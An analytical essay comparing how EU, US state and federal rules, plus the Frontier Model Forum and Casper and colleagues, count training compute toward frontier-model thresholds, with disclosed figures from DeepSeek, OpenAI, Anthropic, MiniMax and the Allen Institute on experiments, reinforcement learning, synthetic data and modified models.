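Under the first version of the bill, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million, which at the same price and utilisation buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. The student could therefore be covered even if its own compute was less than a twentieth of the threshold, though the bill didn't add the teacher's compute to the student's total. The bill's definition of distillation included any supervised training of a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, provided the smaller one ended up with similar capabilities.

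New York replaced all of this before it took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the new definition of a frontier model as following California's approach. The two sentences on compute in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), match California's in every respect that matters here. They are now part of the state's General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026) and apply from 1 January 2027.

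The readings above therefore also apply to New York. The legislature removed a rule on distilled models, which suggests that it didn't intend a student model to inherit its teacher's status. This is weaker evidence about compute, because the old rule never counted the teacher's compute.

Illinois adopted the same two sentences in its 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Its definition of a frontier developer covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with enough computing power, but omits California's wording about computing power the person intends to use. This makes it less clear whether the Illinois Act covers a developer from the start of a large run or only once the run passes 10^26 operations.

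Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises the Illinois total as the original training run plus any material modifications. This reading treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples of material modifications, which fits the words "or other". If the reading is right, a very small amount of fine-tuning might not count in any of the three states. Leaving it out would hardly change the total, unless a developer made many small updates and tried to treat each one as immaterial.

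According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in effect means every major frontier developer. The firm writes that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to publish or file its compute total. California's transparency report covers items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. From 2027, New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements, but the listed contents are names, addresses, owners and contacts. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from 2028, and the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary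 for the work. But only a company that already qualifies as a large frontier developer must hire an auditor. A company that leaves out its synthetic data and calculates a total of 9.5 × 10^25 for its largest model has no duty under these laws to show anyone the calculation.

### Who could settle the definition

California has a process for revising its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" and give the legislature any recommended changes. Under the text in AGORA, the department must consider how easily people other than the developer can verify whether a model is covered, and aim for definitions they can check. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and what thresholds federal law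 and international standards use.

These criteria favour either a narrow definition or one so broad that nobody would need to separate the different uses of compute. An outsider with access to a cloud provider's records has some chance of checking the size of one long pretraining run. It is much harder to check how many tokens of synthetic data a developer generated and then discarded, or which of several fine-tuning attempts became the released model. Before training, even the developer can't know which attempt that will be. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to enact them.

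New York could act faster because the amending bill lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. On a natural reading, the office could publish a counting method like the Commission's annex, or require developers to file their totals, without new legislation. From 2028 it must also report each year on any changes it recommends, and Illinois will have a similar yearly report from 2029. If just one state clarified the shared wording, courts and developers elsewhere might follow it, but they wouldn't have to.

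### Federal definitions

As of October 2026, no federal statute or binding federal rule appears to set a training-compute threshold of this kind. Crowell & Moring describe an executive order that creates a voluntary regime for frontier models but gives no compute figure and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Earlier federal texts did give compute figures, and they show some of the choices drafters faced.

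The states took their figure of 10^26 from Executive Order 14110. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but it gave no method for counting operations. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule under the order (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal would have required quarterly notices from anyone who conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. It expressly counted a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations, while the state laws have no such express rule.

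The bureau defined "training or training run" as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The definition includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but is less clear about whether a developer had to add their compute together. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have conducted either two runs below the threshold or one above it. Both readings are possible because the definition treats "training" and "training run" as the same thing. The later state laws avoid this problem by listing the stages that count toward a single total.

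The proposal, which never became a final rule, had a second reporting threshold for clusters with fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. A company would have had to report such a cluster regardless of how it divided the chips between models. About 50,000 H100 chips would reach that peak with 8-bit numbers, and at 40% utilisation they could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded either threshold.

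In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that restricted the transfer of some advanced models' parameters. The rule counted later training toward a model's total but not the collection and curation of data, and it had a separate 25% test for some models built on existing ones. The data exclusion is more specific than anything in the state laws, but it does not clearly cover generating new text with a model. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

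### Two outside standards

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data and reward models among the methods that regulation often fails to account for. Two standards offer ways to deal with such gaps, but neither has legal force.

The first comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends a fairly narrow count. It treats all numerical operations equally, whatever their precision, and excludes recomputed activations because they don't make the model more capable. The Commission later took the same position on both points.

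The Frontier Model Forum's brief also excludes discarded versions and branches because, it says, the final model does not "explicitly" include information from them. An ablation may determine the final run's learning rate or data mix, and so substantially affect the released parameters, but none of the ablation's own parameters are kept. The brief would count only work whose results are physically in the model. This rule is workable, but the resulting total does not reflect how much research the developer needed to produce the model.

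A combined model's total depends on whether the developer trained its parts together. If a developer joins several models and then trains the result, the total includes the compute for all of them. A chat model and a separate safety filter that runs alongside it each have their own total. The brief doesn't cover models that a developer averages and then releases without further training.

The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, a much stricter limit than the EU's 30%. Leaving out attention for the largest OLMo 2 would exceed the 5% limit, even with texts of only 4,096 tokens. But the brief also lets developers make a first estimate by multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak speed, without adjusting for utilisation. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this gives more than three times the design-based figure. This method can safely show that a model is below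 a threshold, but not that it is above one.

A further recommendation is that, if several variants of one foundation model each exceed the threshold, the developer report only on the best of them in a given period, such as six months. The developer could judge for itself which one is best. The recommendation assumes that each variant has its own total, as on the single-line reading of California's law.

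The brief has no rule on synthetic data, rollouts or the training of distillation parents, which the state laws also leave unclear. A state that adopted the brief word for word would therefore settle how to treat branches and recomputation, but not how to treat generated data.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier, by contrast, count upstream work broadly, including ablations, failed runs, private synthetic data and the training of a private teacher model. They exempt freely available resources, which can change the total a lot. Suppose a student model takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its teacher took 3 × 10^25. The student exceeds 10^26 FLOP, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, if the teacher is private. If anyone can download the teacher for free, the total is only 8 × 10^25.

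Their other exemption, for work done purely to reduce risks, would need careful drafting. Testing a model for dangerous abilities would qualify, but one reinforcement learning run often makes a model both better at following instructions and less willing to help with crimes. Because such a run isn't purely for safety, all of its compute would count under the exemption's wording.

Casper and colleagues compared their principles with a draft of the Commission's guidelines. The final version excludes the compute used to train models that others are distilled from, so the EU is further from their position on that point than it was in the draft.

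The choice between these standards also affects how useful a cloud provider's records could be. Under the Forum's approach, an outsider has to subtract experiments and discarded branches from an account's total before comparing it with a threshold. Casper and colleagues count most of that work, so the account total is a much better starting point for their standard. But they also count work that may never appear on the account, such as training a teacher model on the developer's own machines. And if an account serves several models, someone still has to decide how to treat experiments that helped more than one of them.

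### The rules side by side

The table marks each use of compute as counted, excluded or unstated. Where a text is unclear, brackets give an interpretation of the more likely reading. The three US states share a column because their rules use the same wording. The last column applies Casper and colleagues' general rule to each use.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California, New York and Illinois | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
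|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and continued pretraining | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Counted | Counted | Unstated (counted) | Counted |
| Generating rollouts | Unstated (counted) | Unstated (counted) | Unstated | Counted |
| Running a reward model | Unstated (counted) | Unstated (counted) | Unstated | Counted |
| Training a reward model | Excluded | Unstated | Unstated | Counted |
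| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Unstated (excluded) | Unstated | Counted |
| Public synthetic data made by others | Excluded | Unstated (excluded) | Unstated | Excluded |
| Training a private distillation parent | Excluded | Unstated (excluded) | Unstated | Counted |
| Ablations on separate test models | Excluded | Unstated (excluded) | Unstated (excluded) | Counted |
| Failed pretraining run, nothing reused | Unstated (excluded) | Unstated (excluded) | Excluded | Counted |
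| Discarded attempts at a later stage | Unstated (excluded) | Unstated (excluded) | Excluded | Counted |
| A sibling model released from the same base | Unstated | Unstated (excluded) | Unstated (excluded) | Unstated |
| Safety tests that don't change the model | Excluded | Unstated (excluded) | Unstated | Excluded |

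## How much compute goes into the disputed stages?

If experiments and reinforcement learning took only 1% of a developer's compute, the differences between these rules would rarely matter. Developers seldom publish a full breakdown, so the evidence comes from leaked budgets, company filings, a few technical reports and outside estimates. Most of it is in dollars or GPU-hours, which don't convert into FLOP at a fixed rate.

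### Experiments and final runs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on final training runs, the runs that directly produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The $5 billion is based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute for 2024 and $5 billion in total. For the final training runs, it added up estimates for individual models. It assumed that GPT-4.5, the most expensive, used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90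 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. It assumed that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models used 1% to 30% as much compute as the models they were built on.

The middle of the GPT-4.5 ranges is about $390 million, so most of the roughly $480 million for final runs comes from an estimate for one model. The assumption about research costs matters less, because without that adjustment the total is $4 billion and the share of final runs rises only from 10% to 12%. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research. If Epoch AI is roughly right, the $3 billion for "training compute" is about six times the cost of the final runs, so even that budget line can't be treated as the cost of training released models.

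Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied the same method to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Other R&D spending per $1 on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
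| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

For the Chinese firms, only the spending figures come from the filings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP used to train published models, with assumed ranges for utilisation and price. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's figure covers only services it bought from other companies, so its true share is probably lower than the table suggests.

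These figures are also shares of spending rather than FLOP. Research jobs usually keep chips less busy than a final run does, because experiments involve waiting, debugging and failures. If OpenAI's other work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the FLOP. That is still a small share of the total, so the broad result seems fairly safe.

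A regulator can't necessarily ignore the other 80% or 90%, because it includes both generating private synthetic data, which the EU counts, and experiments, which the EU leaves out. None of the three companies has published how much compute went to each.

### What the 2026 filings add

Anthropic's filing for a US stock-market listing covers much more compute spending, but in less detail. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (Hindustan Times) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) adds up to $640 million for serving free users and estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research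 and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The filing doesn't divide that sum further, and describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, $5.93 billion would buy about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, over 30 times the US threshold of 10^26. This conversion is rough because Anthropic rents several kinds of chip. A model that used a tenth of that compute would be well over the threshold, but if fifty models shared it equally, none would reach it. The gap between the total compute on an account and the compute used for one model is also widening. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

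Anthropic has published one finer breakdown, by purpose instead of training stage. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of its AI research and development compute went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If that week was typical, exempting work done only to reduce risks, as Casper and colleagues propose, would lower a compute total by a few per cent at most.

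### Development runs at the Allen Institute

The Allen Institute's work on its OLMo models gives a more direct account. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity use, carbon emissions and water consumption from creating a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Development runs had about half the impact of the final training runs, or about a third of the combined total.

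That is far below the nine tenths estimated for OpenAI. Part of the gap may be real, since a company at the frontier has more untested ideas to try, but the two figures also cover different things. Morrison and colleagues counted work toward a particular series of models, while the OpenAI figure covers all of the company's research compute, including basic research that may have served no particular model.

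In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates at once for supervised fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. The four attempts together took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or 3.8% of the pretraining hours. The attempt they kept took a quarter of that, or just under 1% of the pretraining hours. Counting the discarded attempts therefore makes this stage four times as large but adds only about 3% to the model's total.

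### DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives an unusually clear breakdown for a large model. Pretraining took 2,664,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2,788,000 GPU-hours comes to $5.6 million at an assumed $2 per hour. DeepSeek says this figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

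The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The design-based formula gives 6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. (With all 671 billion parameters, the answer would be 6.0 × 10^25, six times the EU threshold.)

It is unclear which peak speed to use when converting the hours into FLOP, because DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers but kept some sensitive parts, including attention, at higher precision. Sources also use different figures for the 8-bit peak. Denain and Wu use 1,513 trillion operations per second for the H800, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 1,979 trillion for the H100, although Denain and Wu treat the two chips as having the same peak speed. The table applies each figure to the pretraining hours.

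| Assumed peak, in trillion operations per second | Utilisation implied by 6PD | FLOP if one assumes 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 989 (16-bit) | 35% | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 1,513 (8-bit, Denain and Wu) | 23% | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,979 (8-bit, Epoch AI) | 17% | 9.5 × 10^24 |

An outsider who knew only the total hours, took the highest peak and assumed 50% utilisation would get 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole model. This is three times the design-based figure and almost exactly at the EU threshold. The hours are the same in every row, so the error comes entirely from not knowing how the chips were used. The formula omits attention, so the true utilisation was somewhat higher than the middle column shows, but not by enough to close the gap.

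The formula is less accurate for the long-text stage. DeepSeek trained on about 126 billion tokens in this stage, 0.9% as many as in pretraining, but used 4.5% as many chip-hours as pretraining, or about five times as much chip time per token. Some of the extra time went to the additional attention computation that long texts require and some may have been due to lower utilisation, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to separate the two.

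DeepSeek's excluded research would have taken about 1.4 million GPU-hours if the company's ratio of development to final training matched the Allen Institute's, and about 26 million if it matched OpenAI's.

### The case for counting pretraining alone

DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 0.2% of its GPU hours, which fits Heim and Koessler's 2024 argument for counting only pretraining compute. They argued that repeated fine-tuning is difficult to measure, and that a threshold on cumulative compute had no empirical basis because the research linking compute to performance had measured pretraining compute. They also noted that fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, apart from a small robotics model at about 200%.

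They wrote that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They wanted regulators to allow for this when setting the threshold, and to test the enhanced model instead of the bare pretrained one.

They also thought the exact counting method was not critical while the compute used in the largest pretraining runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a definition that doubles every total brings the leading developers over a threshold only six months earlier. This is a good reason not to worry about small disputes if the aim is to cover the leading developers, but it is less helpful to a developer whose model is at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and who has to know whether the law applies.

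### Reinforcement learning since 2024

The claim that post-training is small is now the most outdated, because developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports the hours behind R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the pretrained version of V3. DeepSeek used 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, 5,000 to create fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total of 147,000 hours is 5.5% of V3's pretraining. R1's own training is only 1.5%, and most of the rest went to R1-Zero, whose outputs helped to train R1.

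Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from R1's outputs, yet its widely quoted budget excludes R1's training. They argue that this makes the project look far cheaper than it was. Adding all 147,000 hours of R1's training would raise V3's total by only about 5%, though V3 may have learned from an earlier version of R1, whose hours DeepSeek hasn't published. The distillation loophole could still be large for a student whose teacher had its own expensive pretraining, but in this case the omitted research compute is probably much larger.

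Later disclosures give higher figures. MiniMax reported in 2025 that the reinforcement learning for its M1 model used 512 H800s for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours. To make Olmo 3.1, the Allen Institute continued the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model for 21 days on 224 chips. This added 113,000 chip-hours, or about 12% of the original pretraining. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost.

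xAI has made the largest claim. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing reinforcement learning compute roughly equal to pretraining compute, and it announced that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. It gave no figure in FLOP or GPU-hours.

Whether compute is measured in FLOP or chip-hours can determine whether a model's estimated total exceeds the US threshold. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining and, in their main text, 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. At the geometric midpoints of those ranges, a chip-hour of reinforcement learning performs about 44% as many FLOP as a chip-hour of pretraining. Suppose a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain and the developer then used an equal amount of compute on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, over the threshold, if the two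 amounts are equal in FLOP, but about 8.6 × 10^25, under it, if they are equal in chip-hours.

The utilization assumption is also uncertain. The appendix to the same article gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. Based on 16-bit peak speed, the 147,000 GPU-hours behind R1 come to between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP at 5% to 20% utilization, and between 5 × 10^21 and 5 × 10^22 FLOP at 1% to 10%. With either range, R1's compute is a smaller percentage of V3's pretraining compute when measured in FLOP than when measured in GPU-hours, where it is 5.5%.

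Heim and Koessler's other two reasons have held up better. Measuring every later version is still a burden, especially when another company does the training. OpenAI and others have since reported that performance improves steadily with more reinforcement learning, which weakens the claim that only pretraining compute has a known link to capability. But this does not show that a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds as much capability as a FLOP of pretraining.

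### Rollouts and updates

No rule expressly separates rollouts from updates, but a developer could argue that only updates are training. How much compute this would exclude depends on g, the number of tokens the model generates for each one it trains on. For each trained token, generation takes 2P × g FLOP and the update takes 6P, so rollouts make up g / (g + 3) of the combined FLOP. This is 25% if the developer trains on every token, 57% if it trains on one in four and 77% if it trains on one in ten.

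Rollouts take a larger share of the hardware than of the FLOP. In the reinforcement learning of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the Allen Institute assigned 160 chips to generation and 64 to updates, so 71% of the chips produced rollouts. This is at the lower end of the 70% to 90% of step time that rollouts took in the measurements described earlier. If the institute had trained on every generated token, those 160 chips would have performed only a quarter of the FLOP. An outsider who divided the total FLOP in proportion to chips would then overstate the rollouts' share almost threefold.

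### Synthetic data

For synthetic data, the published volumes are more useful than the published costs, since developers rarely report the latter. Let T be the active parameters of the model that writes the data and S the number of tokens it writes. For a new model with P parameters trained on D tokens, the ratio of generation to training is 2TS / 6PD, or:

(T / P) × (S / D) ÷ 3

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Many of those tokens were repeats from a synthetic collection of about 400 billion tokens, generated largely by OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. If it had 100 billion active parameters, generating the collection took 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 10% of the compute used to train Phi-4. If Microsoft had discarded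 nine tokens for each one it kept, generation would have taken 95% as much compute as training. Phi-4 is a small model trained on a large model's output, so these ratios are probably higher than they would be for a model near a threshold.

Ordinary distillation through a purchased service can involve much less compute. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If we assume 2,000 tokens per exchange and, again, a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating them took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Training the teacher would have taken far more, so a rule that counts running the teacher but not training it counts very little of the compute the student benefited from.

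### The range for each stage

The percentages below compare each stage with the model's pretraining unless the row gives another basis. They are based on GPU-hours, FLOP, energy or money, depending on the source. The ends of the ranges are examples, not limits.

| Stage | Range | Source of the low and high ends |
|---|---|---|
| Extending text length | 1% to 5% | DeepSeek-V3, by tokens and by hours |
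| Fine-tuning and preference tuning | 0.2% to 14% | DeepSeek-V3's whole post-training; Heim and Koessler's highest case, leaving out the robotics model |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5% to about 100% | DeepSeek-R1; Grok 4 |
| Rollouts, as a share of reinforcement learning FLOP | 25% to 77% | Arithmetic, training on every token or one in ten |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.2% to 95% | R1's fine-tuning data; Phi-4 with an assumed teacher and 90% discarded |
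| Experiments and other development, compared with final runs | 50% to 940% | Morrison and colleagues; Epoch AI's OpenAI estimate, which includes synthetic data |

The figures for DeepSeek, MiniMax's M1 and Grok 4 come only from the developers. DeepSeek's pretraining figures are plausible given the model's published size and token count. The Allen Institute also reports its own figures, but it releases its code, data and checkpoints, so outsiders can check much more of the work. The research spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from listing documents, where a false statement has legal consequences, while OpenAI's come from leaked projections. xAI's claim about Grok 4 is the hardest to check, and it alone accounts for the top of the reinforcement learning range. Without it, the highest figure in these disclosures is a little over 10% of pretraining compute, and whether to count reinforcement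 learning would matter mainly to developers already close to a threshold.

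## Whose total is it when a developer builds on another's model?

Many developers avoid the most expensive stage of training by starting from a model that another company has already pretrained. Their cloud accounts then show only the later work, not the pretraining. A rule for these cases has to specify whether the pretraining compute counts toward the new model's total, and which company has legal duties for the new model.

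The simplest case is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can fine-tune it on a few thousand examples or continue pretraining it on trillions of tokens. Either way, the new model starts from parameters that the first developer's compute produced.

The owner of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access through an online interface. In the EU, a new model that a customer trains on the closed model's outputs is the customer's own, and the closed model's training doesn't count toward its total. Some owners also let customers fine-tune the closed model through the interface, which makes it less clear who has modified it. The European Commission would decide this case by case, and says that control over the parameters may be an important factor. That points to the owner, in which case the customer's fine-tuning would be part of the original model's lifecycle.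 On the all-branches reading, an owner with thousands of such customers would have to add up all their fine-tuning.

If company A pays firm B to develop a model and A then markets it, the Commission treats A as the provider. B's GPU-hours count toward A's model, even though they appear on B's cloud account alongside work for other clients. By extension, if A pays B to modify an open model from company C, A should be the downstream modifier. But if C pays B for the same work, the Commission counts it as further development of C's model. The computation may be the same in both cases, so only the contract shows whose total it belongs to.

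### The EU's one-third test

The AI Act's preamble says that fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the company that did the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company becomes the provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

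The Commission chose a relative test because the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. In the formula 6PD, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. P is the same for the original training and for ordinary further training, so it cancels out and the test compares token counts. A company would become a provider after training a model on 5 trillion more tokens if the model was originally trained on 15 trillion. Comparing token counts doesn't work for reinforcement learning if the compute used to generate rollouts counts.

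Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so that a third is 2 × 10^24:

- **Below the line.** Firm X uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 25% of the original. It does not become a provider and takes on none of a provider's duties.
- **Above the line.** Firm Y uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 50%. It becomes the provider of a new model with a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold for systemic risk.

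If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

The substitute is usually much stricter than the real test. Firm X's compute, 1.5 × 10^24, is less than a third of the original model's but about 45 times the substitute figure. A modifier therefore has a good reason to estimate the original model's compute. For an open-weight model it often can, because the developer has to disclose the parameter count and may also publish the training token count.

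The test's result also depends on which of the Commission's two senses of "training compute" applies. The narrower sense covers only parameter updates. Suppose Firm X also spent 10^24 FLOP on generating rollouts. Its modification would still be 25% of the original's training compute in the narrower sense, but 42% in the wider sense. The guidelines don't state which sense applies to the modification itself. The natural reading is to use the narrower sense for both sides of the comparison when neither model has systemic risk, and the wider sense for both when the original has it.

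### What a modifier has to do

A modifier that passes the test has fairly light duties if the new model poses no systemic risk. Its technical documentation needs to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training data summary need to cover only the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. A modifier that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can avoid the documentation and representative requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes one-third as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will never reach.

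The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. Once the modifier uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training did, the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission and meet all the obligations for models with systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

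The scope of these heavier duties is less clear. The guidelines expressly limit the documentation and copyright duties to the modification, but not the duties to evaluate and reduce systemic risks. The FAQ describes the duties for significant modifications as documenting the changes, without distinguishing the two kinds of model. The better interpretation is that the modifier must assess the whole modified model, because a capability such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack can rarely be divided between the original training and the modification.

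A modifier can also have systemic-risk duties when the original model has no systemic risk. If Firm Y had used 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the new model's total would be 1.05 × 10^25, because the annex counts the compute behind reused parameters. The guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't cover this case, but it follows from the ordinary threshold.

Under these two tests, a model above the systemic-risk threshold may have no company responsible for it as a whole. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is again 1.05 × 10^25. But the modification used only 31% as much compute as the original, so the modifier isn't a provider, and the original developer had no part in the later work. This can happen whenever the original took more than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider in a particular case, because the one-third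 test is only indicative and the final test is whether the model changed significantly.

A series of modifications causes a similar problem. If three firms in turn each add 30% to the model they receive, the last version has 2.2 times the original compute, but no firm has added more than a third to the model it received. The guidelines don't specify whether to measure each step against the first model or the latest one, or whether one firm has to add up its successive updates. A firm probably should add them up, because otherwise it could avoid the test by splitting a large modification into small ones.

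### California's "preceding foundation model"

California has no equivalent of the one-third test. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts compute from "the original training run" and any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It doesn't specify whether the same developer must have done both.

Suppose company A pretrains an open-weight model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and company B adds 3 × 10^25. On the better reading, B's model has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. The words "a preceding foundation model" aren't limited to the developer's own models, and the definition counts the computing power that went into the model, regardless of who paid for it. On the other reading, "the developer" refers to one company throughout, so the original run has to be that company's own, and B's total is 3 × 10^25.

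Even if A's compute counts, B may have no duties. The law places its duties on frontier developers, and a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model for which that person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. B used 3 × 10^25 operations. A used 8 × 10^25, and its own model is not a frontier model, so B's model would be a frontier model without a frontier developer. A person who downloads a file hasn't, in any ordinary sense, used the computing power that produced it, though one could argue that B "used" A's compute by building on it, since the definition of a frontier developer refers back to a total that includes the original run.

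The same thing happens if the original model is far above the threshold. If A had used 2 × 10^26 operations, A would have to publish a transparency report for its own version. B could add 5 × 10^25, change the model a great deal and publish nothing. EU rules would not necessarily cover B either, since 5 × 10^25 is only a quarter of A's total.

When one company pays another to train a frontier model, California's wording could cover both. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. The contractor has trained it, and the client has arguably initiated the training. However, to qualify, each must also have "used" the computing power, and the law doesn't state whether a client uses the machines that its contractor rents.

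New York and Illinois use the same two sentences about a model's total compute, so it is equally uncertain there whether the first developer's compute counts.

### Two lapsed American designs

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, directly addressed developers who modify existing models. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the bill's two definitions of a "covered model". A model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or if it was made by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A copy fine-tuned with less compute was a "covered model derivative", a separate category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

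The condition on cost would have made little difference, because almost any fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations would also have met it. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that many operations cost about $42 million with 16-bit numbers and $21 million with 8-bit numbers.

A fixed number of operations is easier to apply than a fraction, because the modifier only has to know its own compute and whether the original model was covered. But a fixed threshold becomes stricter as models grow. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30% of the compute used to train a 10^26-operation model, which is close to the EU's one-third threshold, but only 3% for a 10^27-operation model, and a fairly ordinary round of reinforcement learning might exceed that.

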